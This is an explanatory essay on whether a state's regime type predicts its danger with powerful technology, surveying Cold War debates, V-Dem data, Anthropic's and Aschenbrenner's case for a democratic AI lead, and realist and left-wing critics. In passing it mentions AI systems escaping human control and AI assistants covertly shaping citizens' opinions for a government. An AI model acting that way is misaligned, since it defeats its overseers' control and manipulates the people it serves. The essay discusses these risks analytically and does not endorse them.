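# Do democracies and authoritarian states pose comparable risks when they control powerful technology?

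## The question and the terms it needs

Political scientists use the term "regime type" for the kind of political system a state has, such as a democracy, a one-party state or one-man rule. In a democracy, voters can remove their rulers in competitive elections, and courts, a legislature and a free press limit what those rulers do between elections. In an authoritarian state, or autocracy, voters cannot remove their rulers in this way. People have long disagreed about whether this difference helps predict how a state would behave with a very powerful technology, first with nuclear weapons and now with artificial intelligence. Some people expect democracies to be safer. Others reply that the way democracies have acted abroad, especially the United States, gives this little support, or that the worst dangers come from the technology and would be the same whoever controlled it.

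The dispute has practical consequences because only a small number of companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, and most of them are in the United States or China. Training and running these systems takes a great deal of compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips, so a government that can restrict the supply of chips can slow a rival down. The United States tries to do this through export controls, which limit sales of a technology to named countries or buyers. Commercial and military rivalry would explain much of that policy, but its defenders also argue that the world is safer if democracies reach the most powerful systems first. That argument holds only if a state's regime type helps predict how dangerous it would be with the technology.

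### Three claims that people run together

Someone who compares the United States with China on AI may be making any of three claims. The claim of comparable risk is a forecast that the two states would do roughly the same amount of harm with the technology over some period. The claim of moral equivalence is a judgment that the two states are equally bad in character or conduct. The claim for equal rules is a policy proposal that the same limits and inspections should bind both.

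In *Superpowers as Gog and Magog*, the British historian Timothy Garton Ash (1986) drew part of this distinction while complaining about West European opinion in the late Cold War. He wrote that some people thought America was as bad as the Soviet Union. Others thought only that it was as dangerous, which he called "a political rather than a moral judgment". He added that most of them had no doubt about which country they would rather live in, since they were arguing about what the superpowers did abroad.

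The claims do not imply one another. A brutal dictatorship with a weak army and no AI industry may be morally far worse than a rich democracy but far less dangerous to people on other continents. A person can also reject moral equivalence and accept equal rules. President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. Four years later he signed a treaty under which both countries gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To sign, he needed only to think that the missiles were dangerous on both sides and that Moscow would not disarm alone. Someone who considers two states equally dangerous may still oppose equal rules because they believe inspectors could catch cheating in an open society but would miss it in a closed one.

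### The Cold War quarrel

"Moral equivalence" became a common phrase in the 1980s, mostly as an accusation. Its best-known statement is "The Myth of Moral Equivalence" by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist and Reagan's first ambassador to the United Nations. Kirkpatrick had already defended American support for friendly autocracies in a widely read 1979 essay. She gave "The Myth of Moral Equivalence" as a talk at a Washington conference in May 1985 and published it in 1986. The conference announcement, the Shavano Institute's *Moral Equivalence* (1985), lists the US State Department as a partner.

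Kirkpatrick described a Soviet strategy to undermine the legitimacy of the democracies, in an argument whose core Muehlenberg (2022) reprints in *On Moral Equivalence*. Soviet spokesmen measured Western societies against the West's own ideals, which no actual society meets, so every flawed election or use of force counted as proof of lawlessness. They also falsely claimed that the Soviet Union honoured those ideals. A listener who accepted both claims would conclude that there was "not a dime's worth of difference between these two regimes". Kirkpatrick warned that NATO "simply cannot survive" a widespread conviction among its members that the superpowers were no different, a passage that Dionne (2016) quotes in *Moral Equivalence and Donald Trump* against Trump's praise of Vladimir Putin.

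It is less clear how many people held the view. Common Dreams (2014) published passages from a 1984 concept paper in which a "Moral Equivalence Working Group" found the idea at almost every level of public debate. The paper named nobody who held it, but cited comparisons between the American invasion of Grenada and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a symptom. Still, the view did have supporters. *Superpower Ethics*, by the American political scientist Joseph Nye (1987), records that the historian E. P. Thompson called the United States and the Soviet Union "two terrorist states" when he debated the US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger at Oxford in February 1984.

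Nye gives the most useful reply to both sides in his account of that debate. A student asked Weinberger how America's client governments differed from Moscow's. Weinberger answered that American voters could withdraw support from any of them. Another student asked whether torture by such a government was more moral because Congress, rather than a general, had approved of it. In Nye's view, Weinberger had confused two questions, "who we are and what we do". Kirkpatrick was right that the United States was a free society and the Soviet Union was not, but this did not justify any particular American policy.

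Nye did not accept moral equivalence either. He judged an action by its motives, means and consequences together. Even if Moscow invaded Afghanistan and Washington invaded Grenada for the same reason, to keep a sphere of influence, he argued that the invasions would still differ in how bloody they were and how likely they were to restore local self-rule. The conservative writer William F. Buckley made a related point in a remark that Claremont McKenna College reproduces. He said that a man who pushes old ladies out of the way of a bus is different from one who pushes them into its path, even though both push old ladies around. Buckley's comparison works because the good man's push succeeds. Nye's example of Vietnam is harder because he thought American idealism had helped to blind leaders to the damage their means would do.

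Two lessons carry over to the question of risk. Kirkpatrick's complaint about standards is partly about evidence. A society with a free press publishes its own failures, so a simple count of known abuses makes a closed society look better than it is. Garton Ash observed that people who equated the superpowers moved between sweeping generalisations and single cases, such as a phone tap or a military alert, and skipped the level in between, where one has to ask "what is the exception and what is the rule?" A comparison of risk has to work at that middle level, using rates and some idea of what each state could have done but did not do.

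### The parts of the risk

The danger a state poses depends on its capacity to do harm, its leaders' willingness to do it, how strongly those leaders are restrained, and whether the victims are its own citizens, foreigners or everyone. Regime type most directly affects the restraints. It may also affect willingness, by influencing who reaches power and what they fear. It has no fixed relation to capacity, which depends more on wealth, population and technical skill.

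An example with invented numbers shows why the parts need separate treatment. State A can do 10 units of harm and has a 2% chance of doing so in any year. State B can do 4 units and has a 4% chance. Multiplying the size of the harm by its chance gives the expected harm per year:

- State A: 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 units
- State B: 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 units

State A is half as likely to act as B but is still the larger danger. If B acquires A's technology and can also do 10 units of harm, its expected harm rises to 0.40, twice A's. Someone who fears A more today can therefore agree on every number with someone who wants to keep A's technology away from B. Much of the argument about democracies and AI has this form, with one side pointing to what the United States has done with its power and the other to what China might do with the same power.

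The answer also depends on which victims one counts. A government may treat its own people far worse than its rival does and still pose less of a threat to foreigners. If all of A's harm would fall on foreigners and three quarters of B's on its own citizens, foreigners face 0.20 units a year from A and 0.04 from B.

The yearly chance that a government does harm depends on both how often it wants to and how often it is stopped. A 2% chance might describe a government that seldom wants to do harm, or one that often wants to but whose courts and legislators usually stop it. If those restraints weaken, the second government becomes much more dangerous, while the first hardly changes.

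AI adds a complication, because not all of its dangers need a government that means harm. Writers on the subject usually separate three:

- Misuse is the case in which people deliberately direct a technology to harmful ends, such as an attack on another country or the surveillance of dissidents.
- Loss of control is the case in which an AI system does harm against the wishes of those who run it.
- Power concentration is the case in which a person or small group gains control that no institution can check or reverse.

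For misuse, all the parts of the risk matter. In a loss of control, nobody intends the harm, so regime type can matter only indirectly, for instance if an open society notices a fault sooner or a government can halt a project more easily. The harm could reach people everywhere. This danger matters most to those who expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks. Power concentration removes the restraints on power. If it happened in a democracy, a new ruler would inherit a great power's capacity without the courts, legislature and elections that had been the reason for trusting the state with it. Present regime type is therefore a poor guide to this danger, because the danger is that the regime will change.

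### Measuring regime type

Researchers have to measure regime type before they can test whether it predicts anything. The most detailed source is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg. Most of its indicators are the judgments of country experts. For example, a researcher who works on German parties and elections scores Germany on those subjects each year. Typically five or more experts rate each indicator independently, which limits the effect of one person's opinion but doesn't remove a bias that all of a country's experts share.

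V-Dem combines the indicators into indices that run from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the Liberal Democracy Index. Its electoral half covers free and fair elections and the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful. The liberal half covers civil liberties, the rule of law and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

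On this index, the United States scored 0.57 for 2025, ranking 51st of 179 countries, and China scored 0.04, ranking 171st. Denmark ranked first with 0.88 and Eritrea last with 0.01. The American score was 0.75 a year earlier, and V-Dem finds no larger one-year fall in American history back to 1789. V-Dem estimates about a two-in-three chance that the true American score for 2025 is between 0.51 and 0.62, a range well below the 2024 score and far above China's.

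Weaker checks on the president and less media freedom account for most of the fall. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints lost a third of its value in one year and, according to Nord and colleagues, reached its lowest point in over a century. Election scores barely moved, partly because V-Dem rates elections only in election years and so carried over its 2024 ratings. The United States therefore remains a democracy by any ordinary definition and is still far more democratic than China. But the largest loss is in the restraints on leaders, which the argument for trusting democracies depends on most.

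Nord and colleagues also sort countries into four groups. In 2025 they counted 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections but weaker protections than a liberal one. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for the executive but lacks the freedoms that would make them fair, and a closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. China is a closed autocracy. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy for the first time in over 50 years, though it is close enough to the threshold that it might still belong in the liberal group. India is an electoral autocracy, so a coalition of democracies that used V-Dem's categories would exclude the world's most populous country.

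These measures describe how a state chooses its rulers and treats its own people. They do not count wars, coups abroad or arms sales, so a researcher can test whether states with high scores behave better towards foreigners without having built the answer into the scores.

### Kinds of authoritarian state

A low score does not show who rules. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz classified the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, based on who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. A ruling party controls these in a dominant-party regime, the officer corps as an institution in a military regime, and a royal family in a monarchy. In a personalist regime, a single leader controls appointments and policy, whether or not that leader is a military officer. To tell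 a military strongman from a general whom other officers can restrain, Geddes and colleagues considered evidence such as whether the ruler had killed or jailed fellow officers. Some regimes are hybrids, and a few fit none of the main kinds. In South Africa before 1994, for example, leaders faced competitive elections in which most of the population could not vote.

The distinction matters for risk because autocrats differ in how far others can restrain them and in what they stand to lose. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after losing office, against 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A ruler who expects such an end has more reason to gamble to stay in power, which Geddes and colleagues suggest is another reason personalist dictators start more wars. Over the decades they studied, personalist regimes also grew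 steadily as a share of all autocracies, until they rivalled dominant-party regimes as the most common form. China, ruled by the Communist Party since 1949, has the institutions of a dominant-party regime, but observers disagree about how far Xi Jinping's hold on appointments and policy has made it more personalist.

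## The case that democracies are safer holders of powerful technology

The case for trusting democracies is that a leader who wants to do something terrible faces more people who can block it, even if democratic leaders are no better as people than authoritarian ones. The fullest recent statement of this view in AI policy is *2028* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party, because the political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for its use. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given much of the reasoning four months earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an older and more warlike version of the case in *The Free World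 Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

### Four restraints on a government

Elections restrain leaders before they act, because a president who may lose the next one has to consider how a reckless act will look to the public. Losing office is also easier to bear for a president in a settled democracy, who can return to private life, than for most personalist rulers. Amodei argues that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government and have no say in what it does. Still, elections come only every few years and foreigners cannot vote in them, so this restraint is weakest when the harm is quick or falls abroad.

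Between elections, judges can block a government's orders, legislatures can refuse to fund its plans and reporters can expose them. Amodei gives two American examples of legal limits on the government, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the army for domestic law enforcement. Such rules make it hard to turn soldiers and spies against the population. Amodei adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, which fits the fall in the American score on V-Dem's index.

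A free press and an inquisitive legislature also help expose honest mistakes, which engineers and regulators can't correct until they know about them. Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who now directs the Hoover Institution at Stanford, said in November 2025 on Stanford Engineering's podcast *The future of emerging technologies* that she expects AI to bring some nasty surprises. "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy," she said, because congressional hearings and investigative reporters would bring them to light, whereas the Chinese government would hide them, as she says it did with COVID.

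Rice's conclusion that the United States should move fast and regulate lightly is harder to accept, because hearings and press investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong. They suit mistakes that a society survives and can trace to a cause, but would be of little use once an AI system had permanently escaped human control. A lightly regulated company may also have no duty to report a near miss.

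Finally, every government needs police, clerks, soldiers and informers to carry out its orders. They cost money, and some of them leak information or refuse to obey. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Needing these people limits what a government can do, and that limit matters most under dictatorships, where people cannot count on elections, courts or newspapers to restrain the government.

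### When machines carry out the orders

Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove the need for human enforcers and so allow repression on a far greater scale. Amodei writes that a government could use AI to read most of the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never openly said so. He also describes AI assistants that could gradually influence the opinions of citizens they had known for years, and armed drones that could follow individuals and put down protests without relying on conscripts who might refuse to fire. Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic police force and army, programmed to obey one leader, would end the risk of both coups and revolts. He thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence could be permanent, unlike any in the past.

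Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is unconvinced that China keeping pace in AI would entrench repression around the world. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he calls that conclusion a big leap and compares it to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy, with repression in place of democracy. This is a fair objection to the claim about other countries, but a weaker one to the claim about China itself, where the government already has the motive and the institutions for repression.

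Repression inside China is a different problem for Anthropic, because a government does not need the world's best model to watch its own citizens. A system a year or two behind the American frontier might be good enough. Amodei partly concedes this when he warns that even a balance of power could leave the world divided into autocratic spheres, each too strong at home to overthrow. If a lagging system is enough, an American lead would protect Americans and their allies but only delay automated repression in China.

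The loss of human enforcers would also weaken democracies. Amodei says that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government might use them to get around its own safeguards. The argument extends to courts and legislatures, which also depend on human obedience. If a president ignores a court ruling, the outcome depends on whether officials and soldiers follow the president or the judge. If machines that answer to one office replaced most of these people, the ruling would lose much of its force.

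### Amodei's list of possible abusers

Amodei does not divide the world simply into safe democracies and dangerous dictatorships. He looks at who has access to advanced AI, who already has political power and who has a history of repression, and then ranks four kinds of actor by how much they worry him:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI and the country likeliest to overtake it, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
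2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They need some of these tools to resist autocracies, but could turn them on their own people.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most of them do not build frontier models, but their governments could seize the data centres on their territory and run models that others had built.
4. AI companies. They have the computing power, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say.

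Amodei ranks a dictatorship full of rented chips as a lower risk than the United States because the dictatorship cannot advance the technology itself. A ranking by regime type alone would reverse that order. His ranking therefore depends largely on capacity, and regime type mainly determines the order of the two leading powers.

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would completely rule out mass propaganda and mass surveillance of a country's own population. He does not think existing American law is enough. The government could probably record every public conversation without breaching the constitution, and until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe them all and infer the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil liberties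 laws to prevent this, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to rule out, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests direct oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

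These limits mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. Abroad, Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also hopes for an international taboo on the worst abuses, and would treat some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. No such taboo exists yet, so foreigners have to rely on the self-restraint of whichever democracy is strongest.

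### Why a wide lead might allow caution

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028, partly for safety. It argues that in a close race, companies release models without proper tests and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, almost nothing would hold either back, because each would gain so much economic and military value from continuing.

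In Aschenbrenner's example, developers need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control a new system, while their rival keeps going. They would fall four months behind if they had been two months ahead, but would still lead by 18 months if they had been two years ahead. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead, and Amodei likewise writes of a buffer that democracies can use to be careful.

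The same calculation would apply to an authoritarian state with a two-year lead. Regime type matters here only if a democracy in the lead is more likely to use the time for safety. Anthropic believes it is, and points to weaker safety practices in Chinese laboratories. But several American companies share the lead over China, and one that is a year ahead of its Chinese competitors may be only weeks ahead of another American firm. A wide lead over China does not reduce the competition among American firms unless a government or an agreement binds them all. Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on them to slow down together.

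Ding doubts that a large American lead makes the outcome safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which extra competitors sometimes increase the danger and sometimes reduce it. That result concerns the number of competitors, not how far apart they are, so it casts doubt on Anthropic's assumption but does not refute it.

A growing lead could also provoke the state that is behind. International relations scholars speak of a security dilemma when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms in response. Aschenbrenner himself expects the trailing state to be strongly tempted to strike the leader's computing clusters before the lead becomes permanent. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread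 of dangerous systems. The most dangerous period would come before that offer, while China still thought it could change the result.

### Values in the long run

Some people who favour an American lead argue that if advanced AI let one state fix its position permanently, how that state treats people today would matter less than whether its society could keep improving its values. Over the past few centuries, many societies came to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to a lesser degree, animals. Reformers usually began as an unpopular minority, and they needed the freedom to publish, organise and make mistakes. On this view, a one-party state might give most of its subjects a comfortable life and still miss most of the improvements in values that a freer society would have discovered.

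Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because "I don't know what the right values are", and so prefers a system that can correct its errors to one that enforces a single plan. This argument avoids the charge of national vanity because it does not assume that present American values are right.

The evidence for this case is weaker than the argument. Taiwan shares much of its cultural heritage with mainland China and has become far more liberal under democratic institutions, which suggests that the system of government matters more than the culture, but this is only one case. Western countries also keep animals in factory farms on an enormous scale, so pluralism has not produced quick moral progress everywhere. Entrenched dictatorships have rarely loosened their control of speech, though the rulers of a Chinese-led future might have less reason to police it if nobody could overthrow them.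 Even then, freedom to complain is worth less when the complaint cannot change anything. It is harder to know whether a democracy would stay pluralist once it held such power. Aschenbrenner calls the temptation to crush opposition "terrible" and hopes that Americans would resist it.

### From a better model to military domination

All this assumes that leading in AI gives a country power over others. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Chinese projects, if they got ahead, would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, replied in *The Race to What?* (2026) that this argument leaves out the steps between getting ahead and dominating.

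Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he questions what it means to lead in AI, since one country might have the best model while another has more robots, more factories and more AI in daily use. Drones also need minerals, energy, assembly lines, trained units and transport to the front. To matter, a lead would have to be in a particular capability, such as a cyberattack that the other side could not detect or recover from. It would also have to be large enough to defeat countermeasures and last beyond the next model release.

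The complaint about definition is only partly fair to Anthropic. In its paper, Anthropic separates the quality of models from their adoption at home, their sale abroad and a country's political stability, and concedes that faster adoption could make up for a weaker model. It measures the lead in quality in months. In an interview, Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months. He thought it would be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers did not train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

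The claim that a lead in AI models would quickly become military power is weaker. Anthropic says that a regime could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that general-purpose technologies have never spread that fast. The more than ten he studied took a long time to spread through economies. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also finds that China is slow to adopt what it invents. Its businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. On his account, a Chinese lead in models would turn into power slowly, and an American lead would be less decisive too.

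A good reply to Bauschard has to supply the missing steps, and several writers provide parts of it. The reply starts with cyberattacks, which need no factories. The first state to get a model that can find and exploit software flaws can use it almost at once, and six months may be long enough to do damage. Ding doubts that such models help attackers more than defenders, but a defender without a comparable model would be at a serious disadvantage.

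A lead in AI could also grow through the use of AI to do AI research. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage grows until it is decisive. Parrack (2026) estimates a related advantage in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He puts the American lead over China in compute at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Over a year, that would add nearly eleven months of progress at the slower laboratory's pace. The remaining chips could run AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. These estimates answer Bauschard's question about what a lead consists of. They also make a Chinese lead look further off than Amodei's warning suggests, and Parrack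 uses them to argue that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down.

The last step in the argument is from faster research to weapons. Aschenbrenner's model is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's did. The war shows what a gap of that size can do, but the coalition had already built its weapons in quantity and trained its soldiers to use them. Bauschard asks how a state could do the same in a year or two. Aschenbrenner's answer is robot factories, which nobody has yet built on the scale he needs.

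Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. Amodei is not sure they would remain one, because AI might locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. Aschenbrenner is more confident that they would fail, but both describe only what might happen.

A leading country might not need to fight. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, which it describes as speculative, Forethought concludes that the leader could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, but only if it tried hard. Earlier leads give some reason for doubt. As a summary of the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes, Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded as others copied them.

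The argument holds if AI soon does most AI research and then most manufacturing. Amodei says the shift in research has begun, and that AI's help in building its successors has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. That AI will do most manufacturing is still a forecast.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's fear that AI will escape human control and his treatment of Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. The objection is less damaging than it looks because Amodei considers these as separate outcomes. Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and if they avoided that, they would have the weapon.

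A more serious problem is that the completed chain of reasoning applies to any country in the lead. If a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate the United States, an American lead would allow the United States to dominate China. An article in Lawfare points out that the only lasting way to win such a race is to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. The more decisive one thinks AI will be, the more the case for democracies depends on their restraints holding when nobody abroad could enforce them.

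### Anthropic's stake in the argument

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips and models it wants to restrict. Its 2028 paper recommends a future in which American AI is the backbone of the world economy and Chinese firms sell to little more than "a narrow group of autocracies". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. The wider industry has a similar interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the contest with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

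Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to look for outside evidence where the company both supplies the evidence and benefits from the conclusion, such as on how far Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. That evidence may be hard to find, since Ding remarks that many of the people best qualified to criticise the 2028 paper now work for Anthropic or hope to. The motive does not make the argument wrong, however, and Amodei includes AI companies among the possible abusers, which does not obviously help his own business.

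## The case that a state's political system says little about its danger to others

Foreigners cannot vote a country's rulers out, and its courts rarely protect them. The country's power to act abroad and its readiness to use that power matter most to them. On this view, outsiders should consider regime type only if it improves a forecast already based on a state's power and conduct abroad. Many critics of American foreign policy doubt that it does, as do many scholars who are not especially critical of that policy.

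### Aggressive rather than autocratic

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a recent article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, makes this argument bluntly in reply to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. It starts from Amodei's admission that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The article argues that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a country a threat to others, so states should be feared for being aggressive rather than autocratic. By that test, it considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing a record that runs from Vietnam to the recent seizure of Venezuela's president.

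History offers some support for this view. Burma's generals ruled brutally for decades without invading a neighbour. Nineteenth-century Britain had a parliament, independent courts and a lively press while it conquered large parts of Africa and Asia, so the quality of its institutions was a poor guide to the danger it posed to Africans. Nazi Germany is the obvious counterexample, since it persecuted people at home before it conquered other countries.

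The test's weakness is that it relies on what a state did with the power it had in the past. That record is probably the best guide available if the state's power stays about the same. But if AI greatly increases that power within a few years, conduct under the old limits becomes a poorer guide, and other evidence, including regime type, matters more.

AI also makes it harder to separate internal from external repression. A system that can find dissidents in a billion domestic messages can search foreign messages too. China already pursues critics who have moved abroad.

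Current Affairs calls China a "far more rational and trustworthy actor" than the United States, which is a stronger claim than its own test supports. China has fought less in recent decades, but whether to trust it with more power depends on why, and its record alone does not show the reason.

### The security dilemma with AI

The same article accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. *Nuclear Proliferation Through Critical Security Studies* (Willis, 2013) traces the dilemma to two sources. The same weapons can often be used for attack or defence, and no government can be certain what another intends now or will intend later.

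AI makes both problems worse. A satellite can count missile silos, but a photograph of a data centre does not show whether its chips are being used to design medicines or to find flaws in a rival's power grid. The owner can also switch from one use to the other without moving any equipment, so a cautious rival has to plan for the worst use.

Amodei has proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop powerful AI first and use it to keep autocracies in check. Current Affairs associates the word with the alliances before 1914, which turned a local crisis into a world war. The Chinese government could easily see a coalition that withholds chips and talks of weakening autocracies from the inside as a plan to overthrow it. China would then have reason to develop AI faster, and Americans would take this as proof of hostile intent. The race could continue even if both governments wanted only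 to be safe.

The security dilemma is a good argument against assuming that a wider lead always makes the leader safer, but it does not show that China wants only to be safe. Reassurance may just give a rival bent on conquest more time, so recommending restraint because of the security dilemma requires a judgment about the rival's aims. A state's political system may help with that judgment. Foreigners can learn a good deal about American intentions from congressional hearings, budgets and leaks, whereas the Chinese Communist Party's leaders decide most things in private. An open state with defensive intentions should therefore find it easier to convince others of them.

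### Great powers under the same pressures

Realist scholars give a more general reason to discount regime type. They argue that no world government protects states from one another, so each has to provide for its own security, which pushes very different governments towards similar behaviour. Kenneth Waltz applied this idea to revolutionary states in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that a new government may try to spread its ideology by force, but then has to deal with the enemies it makes. He thought that few states had ever been radical in foreign policy and that fewer had stayed so for long, and he gave the Soviet Union and communist China as examples of states that had moderated.

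In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that each great power tries to become the strongest state in its region because great powers can hurt one another and can never be sure of one another's intentions. His theory applies to democracies and autocracies alike. It predicts that a rising China will try to dominate Asia, much as the United States came to dominate the Western Hemisphere.

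That prediction of realism conflicts with the argument in Current Affairs, although people often use the two together. If great powers behave alike under similar pressures, then the many American interventions show what a state does when nobody is strong enough to stop it, and an equally strong China would probably intervene about as much. If China is instead more peaceful by character or conviction, then great powers do not behave alike. Realism therefore supports the claim of comparable risk, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer China.

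The early nuclear age provides some evidence for the realist view. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed political systems, but Waltz notes that both considered preventive strikes against China's young nuclear programme. Both also held back. His account of the Crimean War challenges the expectation that public opinion will restrain leaders. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1854, and he says their leaders pandered to a popular "frenzy for war".

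### Would any government be cautious?

Waltz argues that nuclear weapons make almost any government cautious. Leaders who start a conventional war can hope to win it and expect to survive if they lose, so they often gamble on a mistaken estimate of the enemy's strength. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, that estimate hardly matters, because an attacker could lose roughly as many cities as the enemy has warheads that can reach them. The prospect of losing even one or two stops most leaders from thinking about victory.

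Any ruler who still wants a country to rule can make this calculation, even without a parliament or much wisdom. Waltz cites two dictators whom Westerners often called irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he quickly stopped provoking Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, despite his wild rhetoric, accepted mediation in 1977 after Egyptian aircraft had bombed one of his air bases.

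Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent, replied that Waltz had confused what rational states should do with what real ones will do. As Willis recounts, Sagan argued that armed forces have biases, rigid routines and interests of their own that could lead them to mishandle nuclear weapons or favour a preventive war. Sagan relied heavily on American history, so his objection to Waltz is not an argument for trusting democracies.

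Other research suggests that nuclear weapons make states cautious only up to a point. Willis cites a 2009 study by Robert Rauchhaus, who found that when both sides have nuclear weapons, full-scale war may become less likely but crises and smaller clashes become more likely. South Asia fits this pattern. According to *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, Pakistan or its proxies launched limited attacks on Indian territory, and India refused to retaliate in kind. The case cannot isolate the effect of regime type. India is a democracy and generals hold great power in Pakistan, but Pakistan is also the weaker country and wants to change the border in Kashmir. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (2002) suggests that nuclear weapons stabilise and destabilise relations at the same time, which leaves policymakers with a trade-off.

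Waltz's argument may not carry over well to AI. States are cautious with nuclear weapons because retaliation is easy to foresee and hard to escape. A state might hope to avoid retaliation by hiding its responsibility for an AI-run cyberattack, or by using AI to disable the other side's weapons before they could be launched.

Waltz also allowed that states could stay radical abroad if they were "overwhelmingly strong", though he did not expect any new nuclear power to be. Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear that an AI leader might gain that kind of strength. The outside pressures that make governments behave alike would no longer constrain such a state, leaving almost nothing but its domestic restraints. The realist case for ignoring regime type is therefore strongest if AI spreads gradually among several powers, but if one state gains a decisive lead, the same reasoning makes regime type more important.

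### Gusterson on who can be trusted with the bomb

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who spent many years among American weapons scientists, questions the Western assumption that some states can handle nuclear weapons and others cannot. He makes this argument in "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination" (1999) and *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006). He calls the assumption nuclear orientalism, after Edward Said's account of how Western writers portrayed the East as the impulsive opposite of a rational West. Gusterson finds it among both liberals and conservatives. For example, the physicist Hans Bethe, whom many revered for his decades of work on disarmament, wanted nuclear weapons in the hands of "more responsible countries" to deter the Third World from using them.

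Gusterson examines four common arguments against new nuclear states. The first is that poor countries should not waste money on bombs. After India's 1974 test, an official in Washington said he did not see how it would "grow more rice". Gusterson answers that in the mid-1990s the United States spent 4% of its national product on its armed forces, against India's 2.8%, while 36 million Americans lived below the poverty line. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has little bearing on which states would use a bomb.

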